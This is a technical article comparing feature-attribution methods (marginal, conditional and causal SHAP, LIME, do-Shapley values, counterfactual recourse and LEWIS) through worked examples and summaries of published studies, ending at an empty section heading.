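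Under marginal SHAP, adding feature *j* to a coalition changes its term from *b_j μ_j* to *b_j x_j*, where *μ_j* is the feature's average, and leaves every other term the same. The change is *b_j(x_j − μ_j)* for every coalition, so the Shapley average is also *b_j(x_j − μ_j)*, which is the score from the loan experiment.

LIME without bins fits a linear formula to outputs that already lie exactly on one, so it recovers *b_j* whatever the weights. (The software standardises the features first, so the user may have to divide the coefficient by the feature's standard deviation.)

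Suppose *f* = 2*x*, where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is *x* = −1.

| Method | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | −2 | Output here minus average output |
| LIME without bins | 2 | Rise in output per unit increase in *x* |
| LIME with default bins | about −3.7 | Average output in this quarter minus that in the other three |

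SHAP's score is negative even though raising *x* always raises the output. The score is correct, because moving *x* from its average to −1 lowers the output by 2, but a user can't tell from it whether to raise or lower *x*. LIME's default score is negative for a similar reason. In this linear case, a user can recover the slope by dividing the SHAP score by *x* − *μ*, which gives −2/−1 = 2, but this method fails when the model is curved.

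### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the game behind Shapley values does not match what people want to use them for. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) turned this criticism into a test of whether someone given an input, a prediction and an explanation could tell if raising one of two features, with the other held fixed, would raise the model's output.

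They generated 10,000 small datasets, trained a separate model on each and asked one question about each model. In half of the datasets, on average, the outcome was

$$y = (x_1 - c_1)^2 - (x_2 - c_2)^2 + 30$$

and in the rest the signs of the two squares were reversed. The turning points *c₁* and *c₂* varied between datasets, and each feature ranged up to 5 units either side of its turning point. The question was always about *x₂*. A machine-learning model, which they call an agent, learned to answer from labelled examples. They then gave a similar task to people recruited online, 20 for each type of explanation. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions.

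| Explanation | Agent's accuracy (1,000 training examples) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

A generalised additive model sums a separate curve for each feature, and here the value of each curve served as the explanation. People did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition, and the other three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Results varied more from person to person with LIME, apparently because many participants, but not all, worked out how to use it.

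The equation shows why SHAP helped so little. If the model has learned the curve and the background is the training data, the SHAP score for *x₂* in the version above is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{25}{3} - (x_2 - c_2)^2$$

The score is 4.33 both two units below the turning point and two units above it. Raising *x₂* raises the output at the lower point, where the local slope is +4, but lowers it at the upper point, where the slope is −4. LIME with its default bins would have the same problem because the curve is symmetric, so the 99.7% presumably comes from LIME without bins.

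The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people should not read the sign of a SHAP score as the direction of an effect. It is weak evidence that LIME is generally better, because it tested the sign of a slope, with only two features, which were independent and did not interact.

SHAP did better on another task in the same study, which was to decide whether the average age had wrongly replaced the true age of some high earners in a dataset. With 1,000 explained cases for each dataset, the agent was 100% accurate with SHAP and 75.9% with LIME, while people were 67.4% accurate with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME.

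### Later tests

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that SHAP's problem with directions extends beyond symmetric curves. With a single feature, the SHAP score is *f(x)* minus the average output over the background. Changing the model far from *x* can change that average without changing how the model behaves near *x*. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore combine any SHAP score with any behaviour near *x*. Their theorem extends this result to several features and to every method whose scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline and handle each term of an additive model separately. Without further assumptions about the model, nobody can guarantee that such scores predict the effect of a local change better than random guessing.

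The worst case may not be typical, so they also trained neural networks on standard datasets. They moved one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range and checked which direction gave the higher average output. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting that direction. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. They recommend choosing a concrete question and then querying the model directly.

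SHAP measures how much a feature contributes much more accurately than LIME does. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested both methods on models that are sums of known terms, using each term's value as the true contribution. To put the scores on a common scale, they added the average contribution back to SHAP's scores and multiplied LIME's slopes by the feature values. On an additive model of Boston house prices, the cosine distance from the true contributions was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.709 for LIME, where 0 means perfect agreement in direction.

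This test favors SHAP as much as the saddle-shaped curves favored LIME. If a feature's term is *x²* and *x* = 3, its true contribution is 9. LIME's slope there is about 6, and multiplying it by the feature value gives about 18, because this conversion is only correct for straight lines. Across 2,000 synthetic models, the errors of all the methods, including SHAP, grew with the number of features and interactions.

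There is little evidence that either kind of score improves real decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley explanations with no explanation at all. None of the versions improved the reviewers' performance, but explanations made them more confident. The reviewers were judging whether cases were risky, which is a different task from predicting what a change would do to the model.

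### When a score equals a direct effect

Marginal SHAP is guaranteed to match a direct effect on the model if the feature does not interact with the others, so that

$$f(x) = h(x_j) + r(x_{-j})$$

for some functions *h* and *r*. The score is then *h(x_j)* − *E[h(X_j)]*, the average effect of changing the feature from its background values to its current one. If *h* is a straight line, this equals the effect of changing the feature from its average. Correlations between features make no difference to marginal SHAP here. Conditional SHAP has the same guarantee only if the features are also independent.

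Without bins, LIME's score for a feature equals the change in the model's output when the feature increases by one unit, if the model is linear over the region LIME samples, LIME uses enough perturbed copies of the input, and the penalty neither drops the feature nor noticeably shrinks its coefficient. If the model is smooth but curved, the score approaches the slope at the input as the kernel narrows. With the default bins, the score for a feature that does not interact with others is the effect of moving its value from the other bins to the input's bin.

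When features interact, SHAP values no longer match the effects of changing each feature. Suppose *f* = *x₁x₂*, the features are independent and average zero, and the input is (2, 3). The output is 6, and SHAP assigns 3 to each feature, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 6. LIME with a narrow kernel gives slopes of 3 and 2, which are correct for changing one feature at a time. However, the slopes imply that setting both features to zero would lower the output by 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the actual drop.

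LIME's score depends on the kernel width even with one feature. Suppose *f* = *x³* − 3*x*, the input is *x* = 0, and the weighted copies follow a normal curve around it with standard deviation *s*. The fitted slope is 3*s²* − 3, which is −2.25 for *s* = 0.5, zero for *s* = 1 and 9 for *s* = 2. The true slope at the input is −3. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that some widths can also make a score zero under the default bins. No single width is right for every question, because raising *x* from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2, while raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output by 2.

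SHAP's scores depend on the background data used as the baseline, although there is no kernel width to tune. For *f* = 2*x* and *x* = −1, the score is −2 if the background values of *x* average 0, and +4 if they average −3. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes how this can confuse a rejected loan applicant. With the training set as the background, a score may show that the applicant's value for a feature is better than usual, which doesn't tell them what to change. The paper proposes using counterfactual points as the background instead, so that each score compares the applicant with cases in which the decision would have been different.

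## Computing causal Shapley values

Marginal SHAP can't give season any credit in the bicycle example, because it changes the model's inputs without letting temperature respond. Causal Shapley values keep the Shapley formula and change only the payoff. Heskes and colleagues define it as

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

This is the model's average output when we set the features in *S* to their values in the case we are explaining and let everything downstream of them respond.

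### From a causal graph to a payoff

If the features share no hidden common causes, the graph tells us how the missing features behave under the intervention:

$$P(X_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \notin S} P(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j)$$

Any direct causes that belong to *S* take their fixed values. To estimate one payoff:

1. Put the features in causal order, with causes before effects.
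2. Fix the features in *S* at their values in the case.
3. Go through the missing features in order and draw each from its distribution given its direct causes.
4. Run the model on the completed input.
5. Repeat many times and average the outputs.

The payoffs then go into the Shapley formula, either for every coalition or for a random sample of joining orders.

Causal Shapley values differ from conditional SHAP in step 3. If we know only the temperature, conditional SHAP draws seasons typical of that temperature. The causal version draws seasons at their usual frequencies, because setting the temperature does not change the season.

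Few users can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues also accept a partial one, in which the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. The user must also specify whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only in the second case.

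Marginal and conditional SHAP are special cases of causal Shapley values in which all the features are in one group. Attributing the dependence between features to a hidden common cause gives marginal SHAP, while assuming that the features influence each other gives conditional SHAP. Anyone who reads either kind of score as a total effect is therefore making the corresponding assumption, even if they haven't considered a causal graph.

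Heskes and colleagues' software also assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which it fits to the training data. This distribution describes yes-or-no features poorly, so the scores can be wrong even when the graph is right.

### The bicycle example in numbers

Suppose we measure season and temperature as deviations from their averages. The model is *f* = 2 × temperature, and the expected temperature is 0.8 × season. On the day in question, season is 1 and temperature is 0.5, so the day is warmer than the yearly average but cooler than usual for its season. The prediction is 1 above average.

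| Known features | Marginal payoff | Causal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal payoffs, season scores 0 and temperature scores 1. With the causal payoffs, season adds 1.6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is the average, 0.8. Temperature adds 1 if it joins first and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 if it joins second, so it scores 0.2.

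Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2019, use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. Season therefore has to join first, so it scores 1.6 and temperature scores −0.6. Temperature's score is negative because the day was 0.3 cooler than expected for its season.

Moving season from its average to 1 raises the average prediction by 1.6, which is its total effect. The symmetric causal Shapley value is only half as large, even though the graph and payoffs are exactly right, because Shapley values divide the credit among the features.

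The scores for season and temperature have to add up to 1, so they cannot both equal the total effects. Compared with the average day, season has a total effect of 1.6 and temperature has a total effect of 1, for a sum of 2.6. The asymmetric version correctly gives season 1.6, but it gives temperature −0.6, even though setting the temperature to 0.5 would raise the average prediction by 1.

The share also gets smaller as the causal chain gets longer. Suppose *n* features form a single chain and the model uses only the last one. The first feature changes the payoff only if it joins before all the others, which happens in 1/*n* of the orders, so its score is 1/*n* of its total effect. If season affected temperature through hours of sunshine, adding sunshine to the dataset would cut season's score from a half to a third of its total effect, even though season's influence on the prediction would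 stay the same.

The total effect of feature *i* is *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅), so calculating it takes two payoffs and doesn't require the Shapley formula. A benchmark that compares causal Shapley values with total effects should include this difference as a baseline, because it has no error when the graph is right and there are enough samples.

### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct and an indirect part. Take one joining order, and let *S* be the features that joined before feature *i*. The feature's contribution is *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). Now consider an intermediate step, in which feature *i* has its new value but the features still missing have not yet responded to it:

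$$m = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Adding and subtracting *m* gives

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \underbrace{[m - v(S)]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{[v(S \cup \{i\}) - m]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Averaging each part over the joining orders splits the whole score into direct and indirect parts. When season joins first, *m* is 0 because the model ignores season and temperature has not responded, so the direct part is 0 and the indirect part is 1.6. When season joins second, both parts are 0. Season's 0.8 is therefore entirely indirect, and temperature's 0.2 is entirely direct.

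The direct part can still differ from the marginal SHAP score, which is 1 for temperature. Season joins before temperature in half of the orders. In those orders, the direct part compares the temperature of 0.5 with the seasonal expectation of 0.8 instead of the yearly average of 0. Researchers who use the direct effect on the model as their standard therefore can't assume that this part estimates it.

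### The same data under other graphs

In the next table, only the causal assumptions change, while the data and model stay the same. Each cell gives the score for season, then the score for temperature. The last column shows the scores from Frye and colleagues' original version, which restricts the orders in which features can join but uses conditional payoffs.

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal | Asymmetric conditional |
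|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season → temperature | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6, −0.6 | 1.6, −0.6 |
| Temperature → season | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Mutual influence | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The second graph makes no sense for bicycles, but it fits the hotel example, where the model uses season and ignores temperature. For the third, Heskes and colleagues suggest a model that predicts hours of sleep from obesity and sleep apnoea, which might share a genetic cause. In both graphs, setting the first feature does not change the second, so the causal score falls to 0. The conditional SHAP score stays at 0.8 because it uses only the correlation.

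In the first row, conditional and causal scores agree only because the model does not use season. Suppose the model were *f* = season + 2 × temperature and the two features had equal variance. The causal scores would be 1.8 for season and 0.2 for temperature, and the conditional scores would be 1.6 and 0.4. Conditional SHAP gives temperature extra credit because a warm day is evidence of summer.

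Rozenfeld (2024) points out in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that with two features, the conditional score is the average of the asymmetric scores for the two possible causal directions between them. Here, season's scores of 1.6 and 0 average to 0.8, and temperature's scores of −0.6 and 1 average to 0.2. With more features, conditional SHAP is the average over every possible causal ordering, including absurd ones.

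Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation and that people should use marginal SHAP instead. The criticism is right for anyone who wants a causal interpretation, except in the rare case where all the features influence one another. The recommendation to use marginal SHAP follows only for direct effects.

### Whether to drop symmetry

Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition. If a mediator is an exact copy of its cause, knowing either one is as good as knowing both, so they split the credit equally. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, regard this as a flaw because the upstream feature seems more relevant. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories on both sides. One is that people judge causes by imagining events in several orders, which favours symmetry, and another is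 that people trace events back to their root cause.

Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on real data from Washington's bicycle rental scheme. They trained a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) on the date, the season and four weather variables, and picked two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Marginal SHAP attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature on both days. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, while the symmetric causal scores credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the symmetric explanation the most natural, but their preference can't be checked because the correct scores for these two days are unknown.

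Their argument about robustness is stronger. It uses exclusive-or, the function that describes a staircase light with two switches. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and the light is on. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the probability of light at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. The switch added second is therefore credited with 1/2 and the first with 0, so averaging over both orders gives each a symmetric score of 1/4.

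Adding an arrow of strength zero from the downstairs switch to the upstairs one doesn't change the data or the model, but the downstairs switch must now join first. Its asymmetric score drops to 0 and the upstairs switch's becomes 1/2. The symmetric causal scores stay at 1/4. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks that they trained on small samples of such data.

This is a serious drawback in practice because a cautious analyst adds arrows when in doubt, and with asymmetric scores an added arrow can move all the credit from one feature to another. The original version, which uses conditional payoffs, also can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, as the table shows. Asymmetric causal values seem defensible when the order of events is certain, such as when season comes before weather, but risky otherwise.

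*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that dropping symmetry does not solve. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. If half of the applicants are men, half have good credit and the two are unrelated, a quarter of applicants get a loan. Learning either Alice's sex or her credit lowers her chance from 1/4 to 0, so each gets a causal Shapley value of −1/8, even though the bank never looked at her credit.

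The scores can't reflect this because the rule "male and good credit" is symmetric in its two inputs. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different score, which compares counterfactuals while holding some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that Alice never failed a credit check. Under this score, her sex is the main cause. Computing it requires a full causal model that can generate counterfactuals, whereas causal Shapley values need only data and a graph.

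### Do-Shapley values for the real outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, introduced do-Shapley values, which have the real outcome *Y* in place of the model's output:

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Suppose summer also brings tourists, so actual rentals are season + 2 × temperature + noise, but the model still uses only temperature. Season's do-Shapley value is then 1.8, while its causal Shapley value for the model is still 0.8. Both are correct, so a benchmark that treated them as the same quantity would wrongly report an error of 1.0. The two formulas are identical if we define *Y* as the model's output.

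Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions:

- The scores add up to the expected outcome when we set every feature to its value in the case, measured from the average outcome.
- A feature that never affects the outcome scores zero.
- Features with the same effect in every context score the same.
- The sum of the scores for any group of features approximates the effect of setting that group, in a weighted least-squares sense.

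The last condition promises only an approximation. In the bicycle example, season's score of 1.8 stands in for a total effect of 2.6.

Nobody can rerun the real outcome on chosen inputs, so the data and the graph must together determine every payoff, a property called identifiability. Jung and colleagues show that this holds if no feature is linked to one of its own direct effects through hidden common causes. The most robust of their three estimators combines a model of the outcome with a model of how likely each feature value is, and converges on the right answer if either model is correct.

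In simulations with three features, this estimator's feature rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 with the true do-Shapley rankings, depending on the graph. Conditional SHAP's correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.52, which confirms that it can be badly misleading about what causes the outcome. However, the estimator had the advantage of being given the true graph, and few subtle ranking errors are possible with only three features.

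Do-Shapley values also leave part of each case unexplained. They add up to the expected outcome minus the average, but the actual number of rentals on a given day may be higher or lower than expected. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) show in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that this difference can be assigned to the outcome's noise term as a separate score, but only if the noise is additive and the outcome shares no hidden causes with the features.

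### Computational cost

Causal Shapley values need the same 2^*d* payoffs for *d* features as SHAP, but each payoff takes many draws from the causal model. Heskes and colleagues say their version has the same complexity as conditional SHAP, which can take considerably more computation than marginal SHAP. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a gradient-based alternative, reports that the computation needed for sampled causal Shapley values grows with the square of the number of features, and omits them from its large gene experiments for that reason.

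Computing do-Shapley values also used to require someone to work out by hand a separate formula and set of fitted models for each payoff. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, with the known graph, to reproduce the distribution of the data. They then estimate any payoff by intervening on the trained model and drawing samples. If the payoffs are identifiable and the model matches the distribution exactly, the answers are correct even if the model's equations differ from the real ones.

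Real models match only approximately. In 30 simulated datasets, the causal models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a linear model did poorly. All of these models had the correct graph, and Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph and lacks the protection of the robust estimator above.

The paper's second contribution, the Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm, avoids computing the same payoff twice. In the original bicycle example, setting the season changes nothing once we have set the temperature, so the coalitions with and without the season have the same payoff. The algorithm works through a coalition from its most downstream feature to its most upstream one. It drops a feature if the other members block every directed path from it to the outcome, and then checks whether it has already stored the payoff of the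 reduced coalition.

On random graphs with 8 to 20 features, the algorithm was about ten times faster than calculating every payoff afresh and twice as fast as storing past results. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled joining orders, it saved only 18% of the time needed without storage, probably because so few of the 2^100 coalitions come up twice. Training the causal model took 16 seconds. Explaining a single case took 26 min 1 s without storage, 25 min 20 s with ordinary storage and 21 min 14 s with the algorithm. These tests used linear causal models, which are fast to run, so more realistic models would take longer.

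*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* takes the idea further by finding all the groups of coalitions that share a payoff. It starts with the full set of features and removes one feature at a time, but only where the removal leads to a new group. It then calculates one payoff per group and multiplies it by the group's combined Shapley weight. With *r* groups, *e* arrows in the graph and a time *T* for each payoff, the running time is proportional to

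$$r\,(d + e + T)$$

The number of groups, *r*, is about *d* when the features form a single chain and 2^*d* when they all affect the outcome directly. Across 156 real datasets, it was often far below 2^*d*. If there isn't time to calculate every group, the method calculates as many different ones as it can and estimates the rest. Once it has covered all *r* groups, only rounding error remains, while the best general-purpose estimators were still inexact with twice as many payoffs. The graphs were learned from the data and treated as true, so these results measure the accuracy of the calculation, not whether the scores describe real causes.

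The paper also makes identifiability much easier to check. Parafita and colleagues had tested each payoff as it came up, so a calculation could fail after hours of work. Checking the *d* payoffs for single features before starting is now enough, because if those are identifiable, so are all the others.

Neither shortcut helps if every feature directly affects the quantity we are explaining. This is usually true for causal Shapley values, because every input a model uses directly affects its output. The shortcuts therefore mainly reduce computation for do-Shapley values and for models that use only a few of the features in the graph.

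Asymmetric values reduce computation in a different way, by ruling out most joining orders. Companeetz and colleagues group the remaining orders by which features come before the one being scored, since a feature's contribution depends only on which features precede it. In a simplified version of Child, a standard test network, there were 741 billion valid orders but only about 2,000 groups per feature, and finding the groups took less than a second on an ordinary desktop computer. For some graphs, this makes asymmetric values fast to compute where conditional SHAP is intractable, such as when one feature causes all the others and the model is a decision tree.

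Their exact algorithm requires a tree-shaped graph, in which no feature has more than one direct cause. For other graphs, they sample valid orders at random. On the Child network, generating 1,000 orders took about a second, and the resulting estimates had an average relative error of around 8%. Relative errors were largest for scores close to zero.

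## Computing counterfactual scores

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over many coalitions. A rejected loan applicant may have a simpler question about whether the decision would have changed if one feature had been different. Several methods score features on that basis. They differ mainly in what else they assume would have changed along with the feature.

### Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse

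*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) set out the standard search for a nearest counterfactual. Given a model *f*, an input *x* and a desired output *y′*, it looks for the new input *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,[f(x') - y']^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The software solves for *x′*, then raises *λ* and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a feature usually varies, so a given change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute changes favours solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain to an applicant.

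The method uses no causal graph and assumes that every feature it doesn't change stays the same. Its results are therefore correct for direct effects on the model, but they can mislead someone who acts on them.

Suppose a lender's score is income + 2 × savings, with both in thousands of euros, and an applicant needs 8 more points. If savings stay fixed, income must rise by 8. But if savings rise by 0.3 for each extra unit of income, each unit adds 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 points, so income needs to rise by only 5. The applicant would need the full 8 only if they spent everything they would normally have saved from the raise.

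Ignoring causes can also lead the search to the wrong feature. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 6 for savings. In the formula above, raising savings alone by 4 gives a distance of 4/6 = 0.67 and raising income alone by 8 gives 0.8, so the nearest counterfactual is to save more. But when the calculation includes the effect of income on savings, raising income by 5 is enough, and its distance of 0.5 makes it the nearest counterfactual instead.

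The advice can fail if raising one feature lowers another. If a better-paid job were in an expensive city, and savings fell by 0.3 for each unit of added income, a raise of 8 would add only 3.2 points, and the applicant would be refused again despite following the advice.

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove that changing an applicant's features to match a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to flip the decision only if the changed features have no effect on other features. They propose causal recourse, which searches for the set of interventions that flips the decision with the least effort, using structural counterfactuals to predict how the applicant's other features would respond.

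One test of causal recourse used German credit data with four features: sex, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. For one rejected 32-year-old, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. Under causal recourse, waiting one year and borrowing 800 less was enough, partly because a smaller loan also shortens the repayment period. Across 50 rejected applicants, acting on nearest counterfactuals took an average of 39% more effort than causal recourse with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

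The causal search can't do worse than the other method because it includes every action available to that method, so only the size of this gap is informative. Karimi and colleagues also fitted the causal equations to the data, so the reduction in effort is real only if those equations are right. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can recommend actions that take too much effort or don't work.

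### Necessity and sufficiency

A nearest counterfactual is a changed input rather than a set of scores, but *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) studies three quantities that can serve as scores. Let a feature *X* be 1 or 0, and let *D*₁ and *D*₀ be the decisions the same applicant would get with *X* set to 1 and 0, respectively.

$$\text{necessity} = P(D_0 = \text{refuse} \mid X = 1, \text{approved})$$
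$$\text{sufficiency} = P(D_1 = \text{approve} \mid X = 0, \text{refused})$$
$$\text{both} = P(D_1 = \text{approve},\; D_0 = \text{refuse})$$

Necessity is the share of approved applicants with the feature who would have been refused without it. Sufficiency is the share of refused applicants without the feature who would have been approved with it. The combined score is the share of all applicants who would be approved with the feature and refused without it.

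Suppose 70% of applicants would be approved if everyone had the feature and 40% if nobody did. We can compute scores from these rates if we assume monotonicity (the feature never hurts anyone's chances) and no confounding (applicants with and without the feature would respond to it in the same way). The applicants then fall into three groups: 40% are approved either way, 30% are approved only with the feature, and 30% are never approved.

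- Necessity is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, because 30 of every 70 approvals with the feature depend on it.
- Sufficiency is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because the feature would rescue 30 of every 60 applicants refused without it.
- The combined score is 0.3.

Without monotonicity, there can be a fourth group of applicants who are approved only if they lack the feature. If this group makes up 10% of applicants, the group approved only if they have the feature must make up 40% to produce the same approval rates. The fourth group could be as large as 30%, which would double all three scores. Even an experiment with unlimited data can't determine the fourth group's size, because nobody can observe both decisions for the same applicant.

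Confounding causes a different error. Suppose half of the applicants have the feature and the observed approval rates are 0.8 with it and 0.3 without it, but the rates under intervention are still 0.7 and 0.4. Putting the observed rates into the simple formulas gives 0.63, 0.71 and 0.5. Under monotonicity, the correct scores are 0.38, 0.43 and 0.3, and computing them requires both the observed rates and the rates under intervention. The table applies Tian and Pearl's results to these numbers.

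| Confounding | Monotone | Data | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either kind | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| No | No | Either kind | 0.43–0.86 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.30–0.60 |
| Yes | Yes | Both kinds | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | Both kinds | 0.38–0.63 | 0.43–0.86 | 0.30–0.55 |
| Yes | No | Experiment only | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.30–0.60 |

When there is confounding, we can't learn anything about necessity or sufficiency from experimental data alone, because both concern people who ended up with a particular value of the feature. Partial knowledge of the causal graph can narrow the ranges of possible scores, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

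A benchmark on simulated data doesn't need these assumptions, because its designers can compute both decisions for every simulated applicant.

Urbaniak and colleagues object that these scores don't depend on which causal route was active in a given case. In a randomised version of their bank example, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of women who pass the check and 5% of men who fail it. Alice has bad credit and is refused. As a man with the same credit, she would have had a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of a loan, and as a woman with good credit a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance. The necessity score for her credit is therefore four times the score for her sex, although there is an 80% chance the bank never checked her credit.

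The objection is sound if the question is why the bank refused Alice, but 18% and 4.5% are the right numbers if she wants to know which single change would have helped her most.

### LEWIS and its comparisons with SHAP and LIME

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, apply the three scores to model decisions in a system called LEWIS. It needs a causal graph and a record of the model's inputs and decisions, but not the causal equations. If *C* is a set of features that accounts for all confounding and the model's decisions are monotone, LEWIS estimates necessity as

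$$\frac{\sum_c P(\text{refused} \mid X=0, c)\,P(c \mid X=1) \;-\; P(\text{refused} \mid X=1)}{P(\text{approved} \mid X=1)}$$

The sum estimates how many applicants with the feature would be refused if they lost it. Subtracting those who are refused anyway leaves those who are approved only because they have it. For a feature with more than two values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. It can also score features that the model never receives, such as an income level that affects a price only through where the customer lives.

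If the user has no causal graph, LEWIS assumes there is no confounding. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that its scores then measure the correlation between the feature and the decision among similar people, and are causal only if the assumptions hold.

They compared LEWIS with SHAP on four real datasets. LIME explains only individual predictions, so they included it in comparisons of single cases.

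| Dataset | Model predicts | Overall rankings |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | Credit risk | LEWIS placed housing higher than SHAP did |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | SHAP placed age higher than LEWIS did |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | LEWIS placed juvenile crime above age, and SHAP did the reverse |
| Drug | Use of magic mushrooms | Similar, with country and age near the top |

In individual cases, LEWIS tended to assign more importance to upstream features than SHAP and LIME did. For one person with a high predicted income, LEWIS emphasised age, sex and country, while SHAP and LIME emphasised occupation and marital status.

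Galhotra and colleagues say that SHAP and LIME scores are "not directly comparable" to LEWIS's probabilities, so they compared rankings. But converting scores to ranks doesn't make them measure the same thing. Suppose two independent features each add a fixed amount to a model's approval probability. A past bankruptcy lowers it by 0.6, but only 1% of applicants have one. An existing account raises it by 0.1, and half of applicants have one. Under monotonicity, LEWIS's combined scores are 0.6 for bankruptcy and 0.1 for the account. The average absolute SHAP scores are 0.012 and 0.05, which reverses the order. Both methods are right about the effects, but LEWIS reports the largest contrast between two values, while SHAP's average also depends on how common each value is.

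A different ranking is therefore no evidence of a better one unless the true ranking is known. The true rankings for the real datasets are unknown, so Galhotra and colleagues appeal to earlier studies and intuition, which can justify almost any result. In the overall Adult comparison, they attribute SHAP's high ranking of age to age's correlation with marriage and better jobs. In the single case, they defend LEWIS's high ranking of age by saying that age affects marital status and occupation. If age does affect them, a high overall ranking for age could also be right.

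Their synthetic test is stronger evidence. They generated 10,000 records from known equations modelled on the German credit data, trained a random forest to predict a credit score, and computed the true necessity and sufficiency scores from the equations. LEWIS's estimates were close to these true scores. SHAP's scores for age and sex were near zero, although both affect the prediction through account status and savings.

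This confirms that LEWIS can recover total effects when it has the right graph. It doesn't show that SHAP's scores were wrong, because neither age nor sex affected the prediction directly, so a score near zero is correct as a measure of direct effect. Galhotra and colleagues did not report a test with a wrong graph, although a wrong graph is more likely in practice.

They tested violations of monotonicity by changing how age affected the outcome. They measured a violation as the share of people with a good outcome at the lower value who would lose it at the higher one. LEWIS's scores stayed within 5% of the truth when this share was below 0.25, but this may not hold for other models. In the approval example, a fourth group of 10% gives a violation of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The true combined score is then 0.4, while the monotone formula still gives 0.3.

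### Testing top-ranked features with counterfactuals

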